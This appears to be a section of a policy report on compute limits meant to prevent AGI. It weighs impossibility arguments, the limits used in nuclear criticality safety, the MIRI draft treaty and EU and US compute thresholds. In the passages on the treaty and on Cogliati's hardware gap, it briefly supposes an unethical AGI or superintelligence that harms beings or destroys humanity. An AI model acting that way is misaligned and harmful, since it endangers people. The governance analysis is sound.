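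The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the money grows by 5% a round, so a stake of $100 has an expected value of about $13,000 after 100 rounds. But a player who wins exactly half the rounds ends up with 52 cents.

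Guarantees about machine learning usually hold only if future data resemble past data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is not ergodic, so new situations always come from a different distribution, and good results on old situations don't guarantee good results on new ones.

But the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove failure. A process also doesn't have to be ergodic for a computer to model it, since a few lines of code can simulate the gamble and calculate both outcomes. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. They may be right, but then the definition of ergodicity doesn't establish which systems are impossible to model. They also believe that the human brain can respond well to such situations without any preparation, which would mean that at least one physical system can do what they say no machine ever will.

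The usual reply is that brains are physical systems and computers can simulate physical systems. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. That would include a human brain, so a computer could in principle simulate a person's brain and be as intelligent as that person.

Landgrebe and Smith give three answers. The first is that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. They are right, so the reply based on it does not prove that AGI is possible. But they describe themselves as strict materialists, and they don't identify anything in the brain that a computer could not calculate.

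The second is that a simulation needs the right equations and the starting state of about 10^26 particles, which nobody could measure. They accept that a complex system could be computable if all of this were known. That is a large concession, because a compute limit also has to cover programs that people could never write. For example, someone who received the alien package in Cogliati's story would not need to measure any particles.

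Their third answer is that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one life and could not forecast an open environment. But people can't forecast their environment either, so a simulated person who saw and heard what was happening would only have to respond as well as a real one.

A machine may not need to model a person. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess without a model of his brain. To rule out AGI, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that copying the human system is the only way to match its abilities.

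### What performance can refute

If a machine does something that machines were predicted to be unable to do, that is good evidence against the prediction. In 2020 the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller noted that GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that no pure language model could. Guerzhoy recalls that GPT-3 succeeded at such problems the same year.

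Landgrebe and Smith make a prediction of this kind when they write that machines will not cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, the prediction is already false. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^250 possible sequences of 50 tokens, while a large training set has around 10^13 tokens. Nearly every long question people ask a chat model is therefore a new sequence.

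They presumably mean problems that are new in a deeper sense, but AI systems have solved some of those too. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that, for points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in 2026. The disproof could not have been in its training data, because nobody had found one before. According to *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro*, the model succeeded in 48% of single attempts at the highest level of compute that OpenAI reported. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Mythos then found a different disproof.

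Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics has explicit rules, unlike a conversation or a working life. Success in mathematics doesn't refute their argument about activities without such rules. For practical work, they point to weaknesses in the tests. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on one version of SWE-bench, which tests bug fixing in software. It had examined 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Several models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Leading models scored about 23% on a newer test that uses private code when it was released in 2025, compared with over 70% on the old one.

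As Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, the newer test is also harder, and failures like these do not prove that AGI is impossible.

The Ingenia theorem is different because no AI system's performance could refute the mathematics. It concerns the worst case over all distributions, not the problems people usually care about. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) describes a similar situation, in which AI and other advances provide most of the benefits people expected from P = NP while strong encryption remains unbreakable.

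Performance does count against what van Rooij and colleagues infer from the theorem. They write that the AI systems produced in practice fail even its low standard of matching human behaviour slightly better than chance. A simple test is to predict the next token of a text that a person wrote. With 100,000 possible tokens, a random guess is right once in 100,000 tries, and language models do vastly better. If the standard instead concerns what happens as n grows without limit, no experiment could show that AI systems meet or fail it.

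They also write that anyone who thinks an AI is very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. If every success counts as a sign of poor testing, no result could disprove their claim. It would be fairer to agree on a test and a pass mark in advance.

### What a valid proof would need

A proof that AGI is unlearnable has to account for what the learner does not know. Suppose human behaviour is one fixed distribution, and some program imitates it well. A "learning method" could then ignore the examples and quickly print that program, so learning this one distribution is not intractable in the technical sense. The practical difficulty is that nobody knows which program to print. To capture this, one could define a large family of distributions, all consistent with what is known about people, and prove that no fast method can learn more than a tiny share of them.

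A theorem that puts general intelligence out of reach at any level of compute needs an exact definition of "human-like", which van Rooij and colleagues do not give. It should also allow for machines that are intelligent in other ways. In AI-by-Learning, their formal version of the problem, a program is scored on whether it does what people would do, so a brilliant chess move that no human would play could count as an error.

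Replacing general intelligence with ImageNet classification, or the learning program with a child's brain, can expose a faulty impossibility proof. If the argument still works after either change, it proves something false, because programs can learn to classify ImageNet images and children develop general intelligence. The Ingenia argument fails both tests, and Landgrebe and Smith's argument has trouble with the second.

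Guerzhoy thinks that if anyone ever demonstrates a system with human-level language, they will probably do so before anyone formally proves that such a system is possible. Proving it impossible is hard for the same reasons as proving it possible. Cognitive science is not developed enough to provide the definitions, and worst-case theorems don't describe typical cases.

A valid theorem about learning would not be enough to prove a compute limit, because the limit also has to cover finished programs. With unlimited memory, Block's lookup table, which stores a reply for every possible conversation, would pass any typed test of limited length. The proof of a limit for such a test therefore has to use the cap on memory.

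## Can a limit be set safely without a proof?

Nuclear criticality safety, the field that gave Cogliati the idea for AGIT, is the obvious model for setting a compute limit before a proof exists. Engineers handle uranium and plutonium every day under published mass limits, which rest on a physical theory, experiments and safety margins, not on a mathematical proof.

### Limits on uranium

When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases between two and three neutrons on average. Some escape, other atoms absorb some, and the rest split more nuclei. The *Nuclear Criticality Safety Guide* (Pruvost and Paxton, 1996) describes this balance with a multiplication factor k, the rate at which fission produces neutrons divided by the rate at which absorption and leakage remove them. If k is below 1, every chain of fissions dies out. At exactly 1 the reaction sustains itself, and above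 1 it grows.

Engineers can estimate where the critical point is without reaching it. Suppose a small source feeds neutrons into some uranium. Each source neutron leads to k neutrons on average in the next generation, k² in the one after that, and so on. The total is

1 + k + k² + ... = 1/(1 − k)

This comes to 2 neutrons when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Engineers can add material in small steps, watch the neutron count climb, and stop before k reaches 1.

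How much material it takes depends on the arrangement. *Guidance for Nuclear Criticality Safety*, from Canada's nuclear regulator, reproduces limits from an American standard. The limit for uranium-235 is 20.1 kg in a single solid piece of metal but 0.76 kg in one uranium compound dissolved in water, because water slows the neutrons and slow neutrons split uranium-235 more easily. For plutonium-239 the limits are 5.0 kg as metal and 0.48 kg in solution. All these figures allow for a thick layer of water around the material, which would reflect escaping neutrons back into it.

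Engineers base such limits on experiments at or near the critical point. They use computer models for cases between experiments, but CNSC requires them to check each model against experimental results first, not just against another model. If engineers use neither a calculation nor one of the standard small limits, they must stay at least 20% below the critical mass. CNSC also recommends the "double contingency" principle, under which an accident should be possible only if at least two unlikely and independent things go wrong at once.

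The record is good but not perfect. Pruvost and Paxton describe eight accidents in American and British processing plants between 1958 and 1978, which together killed two people. None resulted from wrong data about critical masses. In the first, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, uranium solution leaked through a valve and ended up in a drum meant for wash water. The reaction started with about 2.1 kg of uranium-235 in the drum, nearly three times the limit for a solution.

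### What carries over to computers

The arrangement of the uranium corresponds to the program on a computer. Dissolving the metal in water cuts the limit by a factor of 26 without adding any uranium, much as a better program can do more on the same machine. But a few quantities describe an arrangement of uranium well enough, such as its mass, shape and density, what is mixed with it and what surrounds it. Small changes in these usually change k only slightly, so experiments on some arrangements help predict k for others. With programs, however, changing one instruction can make a working program useless, and testing a thousand programs may reveal almost nothing about the next.

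Even the uranium limits don't cover every arrangement. Heavy water, graphite and beryllium can be better than ordinary water at sustaining a reaction, so some of CNSC's limits don't apply if significant amounts are present. An engineer can check a room for beryllium, but nobody has a list of the programming ideas that would make a small computer much more capable.

AI also has no counterpart to k. Researchers can measure how well a program does on a test, but they know of no quantity that shows how close a machine is to being able to run a general intelligence. They therefore cannot approach that point in small steps and stop just before it. The 20% margin can't be applied either, because a margin has to be measured from a known critical level. The estimates of sufficient speed earlier in this report range from under 10^6 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and none of them is a proven minimum.

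Criticality safety deals with nuclear accidents, and other rules deal with people who want to build a bomb. A compute limit would have to stop people who are trying to create an AGI.

Some of the working practices do carry over. CNSC prefers equipment whose dimensions prevent a chain reaction, such as a narrow tank, over procedures that people have to remember. Cogliati makes the same distinction in *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, calling a hardware limit an engineering control and a ban on running certain programs an administrative one.

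The field's history also shows the risk of relying on a good record. According to Pruvost and Paxton, a long period without accidents before 1958 made it hard to justify more safety work, even as plants took on larger and more varied jobs. Six of the eight accidents followed within about six years. The Cray-1's long record without an AGI is the same kind of evidence, and programmers are also using machines of that power in new ways.

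Nuclear limits can change as well. Greene (2025), in *Comparison Calculations of Subcritical Limits in ANSI/ANS-8.1*, reports that a working group is checking whether the American standard needs revising in light of newer nuclear data and computer codes. Any revision would reflect better knowledge of the critical mass, which itself stays the same.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for compute limits comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a draft treaty led by the United States and China. They define superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

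The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 operations (FLOP) in total. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The draft also bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. Owners must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

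Scher and colleagues call these numbers guesses and give reasons for each. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they limit computation instead. The 10^24 FLOP limit is slightly below the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model. They expect models below that level to be safe with the algorithms of 2025, and want to leave some room for better algorithms. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can download many of these, so the 10^23 FLOP limit is meant only to prevent major changes to them. Models trained with 10^22 FLOP have "so far appeared to be innocuous".

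The 16-chip limit is a compromise between what might be dangerous and what inspectors can find. A site with 100,000 chips is easy to find, one with 1,000 may not be, and one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. On optimistic assumptions, 16 chips would take about a week to reach the first level, 10^22 FLOP, and two years to reach the banned level, 10^24. A hobbyist with fewer chips is therefore unlikely to pass the first level by accident, and reaching the banned level in secret would be slow.

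A 16-chip cluster may still be big enough to run an AGI. It can do about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, roughly 16 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain and 160 times Byrnes's estimate for an AGI. If either estimate is right, anyone who had the program could run an AGI on a cluster that needs no monitoring. The draft relies on nobody having the program. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this when they argue for stopping before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control the running of models too.

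Better algorithms would undermine the limits. If the computation needed for training keeps falling threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. If the trend continued, home computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models.

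The proposal would therefore ban research that could lead to superintelligence, including work on better training algorithms. Monitored runs could use only approved techniques. The head of the treaty's technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China agreed to keep it.

The treaty needs both of its main controls to work, whereas a plant that follows the double contingency principle stays safe when one thing goes wrong. Scher and colleagues point out that AI improves through more computation and through better algorithms, so limiting only one lets AI keep improving through the other. If the research ban fails, the same amount of permitted computation produces more capable AI every year. If the training limit fails, developers can make larger models with known methods.

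*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, proposes an international agency that would negotiate legally binding limits on computation with governments and could lower them to compensate for better algorithms. To do that, the agency would have to know how much algorithms had improved, which is hard to measure if developers keep their methods secret.

### Thresholds in law

European and American laws also use training computation, but for a different purpose. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Such models count as posing systemic risk. Developers may still sell them, but have tougher obligations to reduce potential threats, as Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) explains.

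California and New York set their threshold at 10^26 operations. According to the law firm Davis Polk, operations used in any later training of an existing model count toward that total. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers of models that meet the threshold to publish safety protocols, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A developer now counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, as in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company's revenue has no bearing on what its models can do, so this test plainly serves to decide who should bear the extra duties.

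| Source of the threshold | Training computation (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Extra duties |
| California and New York | 10^26 | Extra duties |

None of these laws states that a model below its threshold is safe, or that a computer below a certain size could not run a dangerous model.

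Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their companies. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to reserve the duties for the most advanced models, but a cap meant to prevent dangerous abilities would have to fall as algorithms improve.

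### Joining permitted machines

Even a proven limit on single machines would fail if people could join several permitted machines into one that exceeds it. Cogliati therefore wants the legal cap to be at most a thousandth of the level believed to be safe.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a theorem shows that no general intelligence can run on a system with at most M bytes of memory and S operations per second. If people can join N machines, the cap on each must be no higher than

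M/N bytes and S/N operations per second

With N = 1,000 and a proven limit of 2 MiB, each machine could have only about 2,100 bytes. The caps on speed and memory both matter, because a thousand Commodore 64s would have about a sixth of a Cray-1's speed but nearly eight times its memory, so a proof that a Cray-1 is too small would not cover them.

A limit set at a thousandth of the dangerous level is enough only if people cannot connect more than a thousand machines. Suppose the dangerous level were IBM's Watson, with 16 TiB of memory and 80 trillion FLOP/s. The limit would then be about 16 GiB and 80 billion FLOP/s, and a Raspberry Pi 4B would be well under it. Yet about 6,000 of them would match Watson. Cogliati suggests restricting desktop computers to substantially less than a Raspberry Pi, which would raise the number needed. If people could connect every computer in the world, the factor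 would have to equal the number of computers in the world, and the limit would have to fall whenever someone built another.

Dividing by N is cautious, because joined machines lose time sending data to each other. A smaller margin might be safe if the connections were slow enough, but justifying it would take a theorem about how much slow connections limit a cluster. Without that theorem, a safe cap has to be set as if the cluster were a single machine with the combined memory and speed of its parts.

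Nuclear engineers have the same problem with containers of uranium. Each may be subcritical alone, but neutrons pass between them, and together they may sustain a chain reaction. Engineers can move the containers apart or put absorbing material between them. Moving computers apart gives much less protection, because a network can carry data around the world.

A US regulation, reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, treats up to 350 grams of uranium-235, or up to 200 grams of plutonium, as too little to form a critical mass. For a mixture, the fractions of each limit may not add up to more than 1, so 175 grams of uranium-235 uses half of the allowance and leaves room for 100 grams of plutonium.

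Scher and colleagues similarly convert different chips into H100 equivalents and add them up. Their definition of a cluster covers chips in the same place, chips with connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, and chips that work together over a network. The last category is hard to enforce because inspectors would have to find out that separate owners were cooperating. One 16-chip cluster needs two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but a hundred of them working together without losing efficiency would need about a week.

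### Could a lower cap be worse?

Cogliati argues in *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* that when nobody knows the dangerous level of hardware, a lower cap may not always be safer. He defines an ethical AGI as one that can correctly choose actions that do not harm other beings. He suggests that one could take the smallest ethical AGI and delete the parts that work out, for example, which atoms other beings are using. What remains would be a smaller AGI that takes atoms regardless of who is using them. The least hardware that can run an ethical AGI is therefore probably more than the least that can run any AGI. If so, a cap between the two would allow an AGI but not an ethical one.

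A cap below A prevents both kinds of AGI, a cap between A and E allows only unethical AGI, and a cap above E allows both. Cogliati concludes that lowering a cap from above E to between A and E could make the world less safe.

One commenter replied that people die if the cap is high enough for superintelligence, wherever E is. Cogliati agreed that the gap wouldn't matter if a randomly created superintelligence were almost certain to be unethical, but thought it would matter if the chance of surviving one were, say, 10%. The commenter thought the chance was infinitesimal.

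Their disagreement depends on two probabilities. Let p be the chance that someone creates an AGI under the high cap, q the chance under the lower cap, and u the chance that an AGI created under the high cap is unethical. The lower cap leads to an unethical AGI more often only if

q > p × u

If p is 50% and u is 90%, which matches Cogliati's example, the lower cap is worse only if q is above 45%. If it cuts the chance of an AGI to 40%, it is safer, even though every AGI under it would be unethical. If u is almost 100%, as the commenter believes, the lower cap can hardly be worse, because any program that fits under it also fits under the higher cap. This comparison counts only the harm, so someone who expects great benefits from an ethical AGI would have more reason to prefer the higher cap.

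Another objection in the discussion is that an ethical AGI will need less hardware as research advances. It might now need a thousand times as much hardware as an unethical one, but a better understanding of how AI models work might reduce that to twice as much. A ban could then be useful because it would allow time for that research. But Cogliati's argument is about the true minimum, which determines whether an ethical AGI is possible under a cap, even if nobody yet knows how to build one.

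The argument's first premise is partly true by definition. An ethical AGI is an AGI, so E cannot be less than A. But E may not be much greater. To plan anything in a world with people, an AGI already has to predict how its actions will affect them, and using those predictions to avoid harm might take very little extra code. Cogliati allows that E and A could be equal if ethics is easy to add or if every AGI works it out.

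The claim that any AGI in the gap is fatal is weaker. Cogliati defines an ethical AGI as one that always chooses correctly. People are general intelligences that fail this standard, because they sometimes harm others by mistake or on purpose, yet most are not a threat to humanity. An AGI in the gap might likewise be imperfect without being catastrophic, especially if it were slow or had few ways to act.

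A cap is also more likely to land in the gap between A and E if the gap is wide. Suppose A is equally likely to be in any tenfold range between 10^6 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and someone sets a cap on speed near the middle. If E is a thousand times A, the chance that the cap falls between them is about 26%. If E is only twice A, the chance is less than 3%.
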